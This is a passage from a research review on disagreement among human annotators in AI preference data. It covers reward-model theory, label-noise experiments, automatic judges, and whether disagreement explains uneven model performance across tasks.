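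In each of two pairs, response A leads by an average of 0.3 points. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 60% of people will call a tie and fewer than 1% will significantly prefer either response. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 27% will significantly prefer A and 18% B. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on winners can't distinguish a mild preference that most people share from strong disagreement in which a small majority favors one response.

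The other approach, a classification model, predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It ranks responses by expected score and measures divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s, which gives a high product only when both shares are large.

These models reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 without losing much accuracy. An older mean-variance method from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) was much less accurate when Zhang and colleagues tested it. That method trains only on which response won, and a 60–40 split is consistent with either a small gap in mean scores and low variance or a large gap and high variance. Recording ties and the strength of each preference helps separate these cases.

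The improvement is real but modest. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly divided. Suppose a developer flags the 15% of pairs with the highest divisiveness scores. At an AUROC of 0.65, about 28% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, assuming the scores of divided and agreed pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. That is nearly twice the rate from flagging at random, but most of the flags would be wrong. The test set was also small, with about 75 strongly divided pairs among 500. The margin of error on the AUROC is therefore roughly 0.07 either way, so the lowest result, 0.58, is barely distinguishable from chance.

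### How pooled aims turn into a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what a reward model learns when it gives each response a single score and the data omit something that affects the labels. They call this missing information hidden context, and it can be who the annotator is, which goal the instructions set, or a passing mood. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

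Suppose 100 annotators compare three explanations of Schrödinger's cat: a brief one, a middle one that is also brief but adds a sentence on why Schrödinger invented the story, and a long, technical one. Sixty want something short and rank them brief, middle, long. The other forty want to know why he invented the story and rank them middle, long, brief.

| Response | Against brief | Against middle | Against long | Average |
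|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief response beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the middle one has the highest average win rate. With the long response's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for the brief response and 1.55 for the middle one. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the middle response to the brief one, although 60% actually prefer the brief one.

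This may still be a good outcome, since the middle response is everyone's first or second choice. But it depends on including the long response, which nobody ranks first. If the developer drops the long response from the comparisons, the brief one wins with a gap of 0.41. Adding or removing one response can thus change how the others rank.

Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the sixty who like the brief response falsely report that they prefer the long one to the middle one, the averages become 60% for brief, 50% for long and 40% for middle, and their favourite wins.

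The theorem applies less exactly to real training than to an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that voters choose from a fixed list, whereas a language model can produce endless variations on a response and changes as developers collect more data. Annotators also rarely compare every pair of responses. The theorem is best read as describing a tendency for a single score to favour responses that win often on average.

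A different problem arises when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 1 unit for each high-income student and raises it by 10 for each low-income student. If 80% of users are high-income, mentioning the grant adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. But each comparison records only which response a person prefers, so 80% of comparisons favour the response that leaves the grant out.

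Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank responses by average benefit, so no training method can fully fix this. Developers would need to know how strongly people prefer one response to another. But giving strong preferences more weight could favour people with the most extreme views, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper also tested hidden context on real labels. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which goal applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows use a cautious rule that ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted score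 distribution instead of the average.

| Training labels and model | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, distribution over scores, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

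The benefit came from the cautious rule, which penalises responses that do well on one goal and badly on the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. With the ordinary average, the two distributional models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the single-score model. The cautious rule suits safety, where one bad outcome matters more than several good ones, but if applied to poems it would favour whatever nobody dislikes.

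### What happens when researchers add noise

Randomly flipped labels weaken the training signal, and several recent experiments measure how much they reduce the trained model's quality. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10–30% of the labels before training a language model. With ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the model's quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose.

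Damage can build up when developers repeat the training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) ran three rounds of DPO, and at its highest noise setting, 0.7, the win rate fell from 49.2% after one round to 42.8% after three. Ordinary data should contain far less noise, so this result doesn't show how much errors usually accumulate.

The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained a reward model on labels that rated each preference's strength on a seven-point scale, then corrupted those labels in two ways.

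| Corruption | Share of labels changed | Average RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 |
| Moved one step up or down the scale | 50% | 0.829 |
| Moved one step up or down the scale | 100% | 0.846 |
| Replaced with a random label | 25% | 0.804 |
| Replaced with a random label | 100% | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one step made no visible difference. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, but it can't reverse the winner. When annotators agree on which response is better, disagreement about how much better it is therefore seems to do little harm. Small differences in the table are unreliable, though. The reasoning score rose from 0.804 to 0.881 when every label moved, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of corrupting the data.

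These experiments are good evidence about labeling mistakes but much weaker evidence about differences in taste. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps labels at random to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", without distinguishing among the three. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is more realistic because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair. But it assumes that all the labels reflect one general human intention, and it attributes departures from that intention to causes such as distraction and malicious editing. Both experiments define the original label as correct, so a model that ignores every minority preference can get a perfect score.

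Estimates of noise in real datasets have a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those labels had been flipped at random, evenly across the data, no model could predict more than 61% of the labels. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues' model predicted 72.6% of the helpfulness labels, so either some of the supposed noise is predictable or the estimate is too high.

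Luo and colleagues show why nobody can separate mistakes from minority views with one label per pair. Suppose a detector knows the true score gap g and has to decide whether a label was flipped, when flips are as likely as not. Even the best detector will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|g|)

For a 60–40 pair, the error is 40%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It falls to 1% only when 99% of people prefer the same response.

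Luo and colleagues' own method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A label with a weight of 1 is fully trusted, one with a weight of 0.5 has no influence, and one with a weight of 0 is reversed in training. Labels keep full weight unless the model clearly contradicts them. The method worked well on swapped labels, and its win rate did not fall as the share of swaps rose from 10% to 30%. They found that it even beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, perhaps because those contained mistakes too.

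On a subjective question, the same method could reverse honest labels. If 90% of people prefer a brief answer, one annotator in ten will sincerely choose the long one, and a model that has learned the majority's preference will predict the opposite. Training could then treat that annotator's label as a preference for the brief answer. This is harmless if the label was a mistake, but otherwise it removes the minority from the data more thoroughly than a majority vote, which doesn't rely on a model's prediction to decide who was wrong.

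### Automatic judges on divided pairs

Automatic judges can call a tie when neither response is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, to check whether it would call ties. The table shows how often it picked a winner.

| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
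| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people saw a tie, so it did respond to similarity between responses, but disagreement between people did not have the same effect. On MultiPref, it picked a winner as often for pairs that divided people as for pairs where they agreed on the winner. The pattern is weaker on HelpSteer2, where the rate for all diverging pairs falls between the rates for ties and agreed winners, but the rate for strongly divided pairs is again similar to the rate for agreed winners.

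Zhang and colleagues also examined pairs with divided labels in which one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused. The judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. When both responses refused, it usually preferred refusals that suggested professional help or offered another solution, and it chose a response that plainly stated an inability to comply only 22% of the time.

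The 68% alone does not prove that the judge was more permissive than people, because the annotators on those pairs may have leaned the same way. But the judge's preference is still a concern for developers with a consistent policy. If a company decides that its model should refuse whenever a substantial minority of people would consider an answer unsafe, the model will lose most of these comparisons, and its score for general ability will fall because of a policy decision.

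Zhang and colleagues used their classification model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, by divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were unclear. In six of those, a model asked the user what they meant, and that response lost five times. In a separate test on unclear requests, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked for clarification.

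The samples are small and the judges are no longer current, so the exact rates may have changed. The paper recommends removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That would be fairer to models that refuse, but then nobody would test how models handle requests that people disagree about. Scoring those prompts separately would avoid both problems.

Some of the decisiveness comes from how developers read a judge's output. A judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. If it gives 55% to A and 45% to B, they record only A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the average of this distribution consistently worked better than using the most likely verdict.

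The judge's probabilities describe its own uncertainty, though, which may not match how divided people are. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges can give inconsistent scores when they rate the same output again. A judge could be uncertain about a hard arithmetic problem on which every careful person would agree, or certain about a poem that divides readers.

### Checking a judge when several ratings are acceptable

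When developers check an automatic judge against human labels, they usually combine the labels into one correct answer per item. If people are divided, the judge scores higher by matching the larger group.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the judge with individual people instead. Their test checks whether the judge's labels are as close to the other annotators' labels as a randomly chosen annotator's would be. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one language model passed.

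This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but it still favors judges that follow the majority. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a judge that always gives the majority's answer matches a random person 60% of the time, while two random people match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The judge would score higher than a human annotator even though it never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer. Calderon and colleagues include a modified version of the test for subjective tasks, which is meant to respect minority opinions.

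*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further problem, which can arise even when people and the judge see an item the same way. An annotator may think more than one rating is reasonable, but most forms allow only one, so how people choose between acceptable ratings affects the data.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a response is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, forty think only "no" is, and twenty would accept either. If the twenty answer "no" when they have to choose, 40% of the labels are "yes". If they answer "yes", 60% are. A developer who blocks responses that at least half of people call toxic would block this one only in the second case, although the raters' opinions are the same in both. An automatic judge that also rates both answers as reasonable, but outputs the opposite one when it has to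 choose, will appear to disagree with the twenty.

A judge can also match raters' forced answers while differing from them on which ratings are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues show that the same set of forced answers is compatible with infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion. They recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable (a "response set") and comparing people and judges on these sets.

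They tested 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Standard validation sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. When the task was to rate the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added an error of 0.28 to that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

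The datasets contained no response sets from people, which weakens the result. The team observed how the language models resolved uncertain cases, then simulated human raters who resolved them in a similar range of ways. The 31% therefore shows how badly standard validation can fail under plausible conditions, but not how often it does. The remedy is still worth trying because it needs little extra data. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. For plain yes-or-no questions, a clearly defined "maybe" option can also solve much of the problem.

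Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study asked people to accept or reject each response separately, and its results show how much information is lost when only the winner is recorded. The response in one of the three positions won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but most raters accepted it on 73 of the 107. Another position had the most wins, with 57, but not the most acceptances. Ties were common because each prompt had only three raters, and the tie-breaking rule probably explains part of that position's lead in wins.

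### Whether one score is enough

There is a good case for keeping a single score, because a language model normally gives one answer to each request, so developers eventually have to turn any distribution into a ranking, whether by averaging or using a cautious rule. Zhang and colleagues' best mean-variance model was also only about as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting which response people choose (0.664 against 0.663 on MultiPref).

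Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that Bradley–Terry, which gives each response a single score, can rank responses by their true average value. This holds if each response's departures from its average are independent and follow the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Plain inattention may come close to meeting these conditions. A single score can also record how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model trained on graded labels predicted the strength of preference to within one step for 72.5% of test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best model trained on the same labels with an older method.

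But accuracy is the wrong test of whether a model captures disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A, the best guess for a random person is A, whether or not the model accounts for the other 40%. The condition in the favourable proof also fails when disagreement depends on what a response says. Mentioning the Pell Grant affects two groups of students in opposite ways, while correcting a spelling mistake pleases nearly everyone, so the spread of opinion differs from one response to another.

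A reward model that gives each response a single score can't fit some patterns of preference. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This happens if three equal groups rank them A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each preference requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between the two scores, so the three gaps should add up to 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because the comparisons start and end at A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

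Dong and colleagues argue that better reward models may run into this problem more often. A crude model that can't tell B from C never has to rank them. A model that detects more differences loses less information, but it also has to make more comparisons that may conflict. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

How much this matters depends on how common such cycles are. They can't arise if annotators differ only in their favourite length and like responses less the further they are from it, but they can when people weigh several qualities differently. Mean-variance models would not help, because they also rank responses by a single average and so can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle.

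For many requests that divide raters, supplying the missing context may be more useful than predicting a wider distribution. If the request includes the fact that a student's family has a low income, the reward model can give the grant a high score for that student and a low score for others, and one number per response is enough. If the request lacks this information, the language model can ask for it. Developers who want the model to ask also have to check their judges, because those that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to give responses lower scores for asking.

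## Whether disagreement explains uneven model performance across tasks

Models often score higher on tasks where people agree about the answer. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Correctness* that reward models reach 95% accuracy on the objective parts of RewardBench, a standard test. When they asked similar models to pick the better of two pieces of creative writing, many did little better than chance. Human disagreement could explain this gap, but so could other causes that call for different remedies.

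### Three explanations for one pattern

A model may be equally good at two tasks but score lower on one because that task's test labels are unreliable. If people split 60–40 between two explanations of Schrödinger's cat and the test records one person's choice, no model can match more than 60% of such labels on average. More reliable labels would raise the score without any change to the model.

Another possible explanation is training noise. The model may really be worse at the task because it learned from labels that contradicted one another. In that case, developers need cleaner training labels, or more of them.

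The last possibility is that disagreement and weak performance share a cause. Raters tend to disagree on tasks without a checkable answer, and these tasks also tend to lack other things that help training, such as a program that can grade every attempt. If they do share a cause, removing the disagreement would do little to improve performance.

All three can be true at once. To show that disagreement itself affects performance, researchers have to change the amount of disagreement and keep everything else the same. Most available studies instead compare items or tasks that differ in many ways.

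### Scores on items that divide people

The clearest evidence for a link comes from sorting test items by how much people agreed on them. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The paper compared the most common human label with the answers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long outdated. The last two columns give Krippendorff's alpha.

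| People who chose the most common label | Share of items | People with one another | Model with the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The model's agreement with people falls by more than half from the top row to the third. Yet it appears to do far better than people on the items that divide them most, and about as well as a person over all items.

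This happens partly because the comparison favours the model. When five people split 3–2, only four of the ten possible pairs of people match, but a model that gives the majority's answer gets full credit. Sorting the items by human agreement also guarantees that people score 1.00 on items where they were unanimous and badly on items chosen because they disagreed.

Elangovan and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by adding a labeller that answered at random. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they never match each other, but a random answer matches each of them half the time. The random labeller therefore looks better than a person on divided items, and its weakness only becomes obvious on items where people agree.

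The fall from 0.83 to 0.37 is harder to interpret, because an unreliable majority label and a weak model would both produce it. Take a yes-or-no question on which each person is independently right with probability q, and suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand. The probability that a 3–2 majority is right is

q³(1 − q)² / [q³(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q)³] = q

If each person picks the correct label with probability q = 0.9, five people will be unanimous on about 59% of items, close to the real figure. A perfect model would then match 90% of the 3–2 majorities and nearly all of the 4–1 majorities. Claude 3 Sonnet matched only 61% of the 3–2 majorities and 78% of the 4–1 majorities, so on this assumption it really was worse at those items. But people are probably less reliable on hard items than on easy ones. If q is only 0.6 on the items that split people 3–2, even a perfect model would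 match just 60% of the majorities, and noise in the test labels could explain all of the model's low score there.

The unanimous items are more informative because their labels are much less likely to be wrong. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the model matched only 80% of the labels that all five annotators had chosen. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the 20% it missed.

The pattern also does not hold for some subjective qualities. When Mistral Large, another older model, rated the coherence of the *SummEval* summaries, its alpha with the experts' median score was 0.35 on summaries where the experts were unanimous and 0.55 on those where they were most divided. The way the model used the five-point scale probably explains this. The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale, but Mistral Large never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5.

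*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* provides newer evidence from dialogue. The automatic judge's yes-or-no answers matched people's 93% of the time on turns where all five annotators agreed, and about 76% of the time where only two chose the winning label. On a five-point scale, the figures were 0.63 and 0.34. These agreement groups must come from a scale with more than two points, because five yes-or-no answers always give one side at least three votes.

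The paper concludes that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. This is a common-cause explanation, in which the same confusing turn is hard for both the annotators and the judge, but test noise would explain the figures equally well.

### Correcting a score for its ceiling

Researchers can estimate how much of a gap comes from test noise if they know the ceiling on each task. Suppose a model's predictions are unrelated to the random errors in people's ratings. Its correlation with the observed ratings then equals its correlation with the ratings that an unlimited panel would give, multiplied by the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling removes the effect of the noise:

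corrected correlation = observed correlation / ceiling

Cumlin published the figures needed to do this for DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the sound quality of a speech recording. The test used 2,500 clips with five ratings each. The ceilings are values of ρ-Perfect, and the last column shows the results after the correction.

| Speech clips | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
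|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Limited to a band of frequencies | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Distorted in bursts | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The correction reduces the gap between the band-limited clips and the burst-distorted ones from 0.54 to 0.40, so the ceiling accounts for about a quarter of it. The same calculation for the clean clips gives about a third. Most of the program's shortfall on burst-distorted clips would remain even with perfect ratings.

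The ceiling falls when items are similar in quality, so a low ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that people disagreed more. Clean recordings, for instance, probably all sound fairly good. If the noise in the average ratings has a variance of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.95 when those averages have a variance of 1, but only 0.82 when they have a variance of 0.3. A narrow range of quality may therefore explain some of what the correction attributes to noisy ratings. Kappa falls in a similar way when nearly every output is good.

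The correction also covers only random errors in the test, so any damage that noisy ratings did during training would be part of the remaining gap. The one-quarter figure comes from ratings of sound and can't be applied to written answers. Few tests of language models publish enough labels per item to repeat the calculation.

### Reward models that differ on facts and converge on taste

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) compared seven reward models in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. The models' accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on everyday subjective requests from Arena. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 scored 62.1% and 62.3% on the subjective requests.

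Test noise would produce this kind of convergence, because random labels hide differences between models. Jia and colleagues attribute the apparent ceiling of about 70% to human disagreement, citing earlier findings that people agree on 70–80% of preference labels. But 70% agreement is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 70% to 82%, and 80% agreement with one from 80% to 89%. The best model could be almost at the ceiling or about 20 points below it. Each Arena label comes from one user, so the data can't narrow the range.

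Two annotators reviewed 50 of the Arena pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. The users may often have been choosing between two good answers for reasons that nobody else could guess. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, offers a similar explanation for poor results on subjective tests. A model that rewards brevity will score poorly if the test's annotators prefer long answers, even if it judges usefulness well.

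Jia and colleagues then gave models criteria for choosing between responses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each pair and wrote criteria that would favour one response or the other, such as a preference for concise answers. GPT-4.1 picked the response that matched the criteria about 92% of the time. This suggests that models can identify how two responses differ and mainly lack information about what the user wants.

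The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-4o had derived the criteria from the same two responses. GPT-4.1 was matching a description to its source, which is easier than predicting a person's choice from preferences they had stated in advance. When the team replaced some of the criteria with ones that favoured the other response, GPT-4.1's accuracy was only about 72%.

### One set of labels, very different scores

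If noisy test labels were the main reason for low scores, every model would do badly on the same test. Ying and colleagues provide a good check on this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear failures to follow the request. Three annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two annotators favoured the same text.

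The table shows the accuracy of seven reward models. Some give a score directly, while others write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Reward model | Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Direct score | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Direct score | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Direct score | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Direct score | 46.8% | 51.2% |
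| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The direct-scoring models averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues compare this with 81.8% for models that reason first, which is one model's English score. The three reasoning models averaged about 65%, or 58% without the best one, so writing out the reasoning is not enough to explain the difference. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Without those two, the direct-scoring models averaged 54.7%.

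The best model's score still rules out the simplest version of the test-noise explanation. It scored 81.8% on 1,200 English pairs, with a margin of error of about two points, so the highest score possible with these labels must be close to 80% or higher. Models that scored around 50% were far below that limit.

It is less clear what the best model had learned. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A model could have scored higher by favouring longer texts. The 81.8% would then be weaker evidence that the model could judge literary quality, but the labels would still be far from random.

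The spread of scores is consistent with training noise, since the weaker models may have learned from worse labels. It also fits the common-cause explanation, because the models had different training. AceMath's developers built it to judge mathematics, so it may have failed on fiction for reasons unrelated to disagreement among annotators.

The lowest score in the reward-model table is much less informative. AceMath got 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which appears to be 2 of 11 pairs correct. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, and Ying and colleagues tested 21 models on those poems, so one such result is unsurprising.

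The English scriptwriting results are harder to attribute to chance. Of 14 language models acting as judges, 13 scored below 50%, and the average was 32%. The percentages imply about 23 pairs. The judges probably share many habits, so these are not 14 independent results, but three matched only 4 of the 23 labels, and random guessing would do that badly or worse about once in 800 attempts. RM-Mistral matched 18. The most likely explanation is that most of the judges consistently preferred a different kind of script from the annotators. Only four people labelled the English texts, after eight hours of training on a shared rubric, so even a perfect score would show only that a model shared those four people's standards.

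### Failures on questions with a clear answer

Models also perform unevenly across tasks where taste plays no part. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to answer four related questions correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the sets.

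Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People found counting objects and reading text in pictures especially easy, while models did comparatively badly on both. Models almost always solved the logical deductions, which people got wrong most often. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Agreement among people did not predict model accuracy either. Models averaged 89% on questions that all four human testers had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. A reviewer attributed nearly all the human errors to the testers rather than to unclear questions. Unlike MNLI, this test has an answer key that doesn't depend on a vote. The link between agreement and accuracy would plausibly be weaker when the correct label doesn't come from the people who disagree.

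Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved, which limits this comparison. Human agreement varies little across these questions, and those that were easy for both people and models are excluded. The results show that models can fail on questions where people largely agree, but they do not show that agreement and accuracy are unrelated in general.

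*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a larger failure on questions with definite answers, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%). These results are from mid-2026, and newer models have since replaced all six.

Objective tests can have bad labels too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The reference answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. A model that always gave the right answer could lose up to 16 points on these questions. Developers who correct only their subjective scores for noise will therefore make the gap between subjective and objective tasks look smaller than it is.

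### What noisy training labels cost

The best way to test the training-noise explanation is to change the labels while keeping the task fixed. Several teams have done this on mathematics and code, where they can check the results against known correct answers.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained small models to write short Python programs, marked each attempt with software tests, and randomly reversed some of the results. With no results reversed, training raised the average score of one model, Qwen3 8B, from about 0.49 to 0.89. Reversing up to 20% of the results lowered the trained score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Performance fell sharply only at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval for 20% reversal runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

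Annotators who agree 73% of the time behave like people who flip about 16% of their labels at random. Ordinary disagreement would do little damage if preference labels worked like these test results, but errors in human labels usually persist once recorded. The main experiment reversed all the results for a problem together and drew new errors each time the problem came up, so a model that saw the problem again would probably get the right signal.

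*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) suggests that persistent errors are more harmful. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were in fact correct. After they removed these, training with wrong answers for 10% of the problems lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and training with wrong answers for all of them lowered it by nearly 10%. The model trained on only wrong answers still did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

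Their most realistic experiment used mistakes people had actually made. They took 600 questions that ask a model to translate plain English into a database query, and found that 372 of the reference queries needed correction. Models trained on the original set were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. This is good evidence that bad labels can make models less accurate. But it took errors in 62% of the items to produce that drop, and each error could be identified and fixed, which isn't possible when two people simply like different stories.

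In experiments on preference labels, random noise also had small effects. In *Learning Where It Matters*, swapping 20% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of ordinary direct preference optimization from 63.3% to 62.9%, and swapping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. When the swaps depended on response length, swapping only 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%. Wu found that a small reward model stayed above 61% with 30% of its labels swapped at random and fell to chance only at 50%.

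The labels in both preference experiments contained natural disagreement before anyone added noise. The results therefore show how much a model suffers when noise is added to such labels, but not how much it would gain if the original disagreement disappeared. Together with the mathematics and code experiments, they make random training noise an unlikely explanation for gaps of 20 or 30 points between tasks. Systematic differences between annotators and users could do much more harm, and developers can't detect them from an agreement score.

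### Checking, difficulty and data

Automatic checking is probably the strongest rival explanation, because it helps models both during training and afterwards. A computer can mark millions of attempts at a programming problem, and a model can learn from each result. Short stories can't be checked this way, and although developers can score them with a reward model, its scores depend on the labels it learned from.

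Checking also helps a finished model choose among its own answers. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has only a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 100 attempts will include a right answer more than 99% of the time. A developer with a reliable checker can find that answer. Otherwise, the obvious method is to pick the most common answer, but *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that this stops improving results when the model can't tell correct answers from plausible mistakes.

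Ease of checking doesn't exactly match the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Sudoku and factual recall are both objective, but a solved Sudoku is far easier to check than to produce, while checking a recalled fact without looking it up takes the same knowledge as recalling it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports an earlier finding that models can improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. If ease of checking explains uneven performance, models should improve more slowly on objective tasks that are laborious to check, even though evidence could settle every dispute about them. If disagreement explains it, those tasks should cause trouble only when annotators disagree.

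Difficulty complicates this comparison. The same paper found that models are better at checking answers on tasks they are better at solving. A high score on an easily checked task may therefore mean that checking improved the training, or that the task was easier for the model both to solve and to check.

The tasks that are difficult for a model can also differ from those that are difficult for a person. Kelly and colleagues measured how much extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's current models. Reducing its reasoning effort from high to low cut its score for consistent success by 42 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but by only 3 points on vision. Part of the unevenness therefore depends on whether a model can work through a task in words, which has little to do with annotators. The vision results also show that a definite answer doesn't ensure that models do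 well, since they still make mistakes counting objects in a picture, even though the count is easy to check.

There is less direct evidence on whether the amount of training data explains the uneven performance. AceMath's poor results on creative writing suggest that relevant data matters. However, Jia and colleagues report that *WorldPM* found no steady improvement on subjective preferences as models and datasets grew. This counts against a simple shortage of data, unless noisy test labels hid the improvement.

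### An experiment that could separate the explanations

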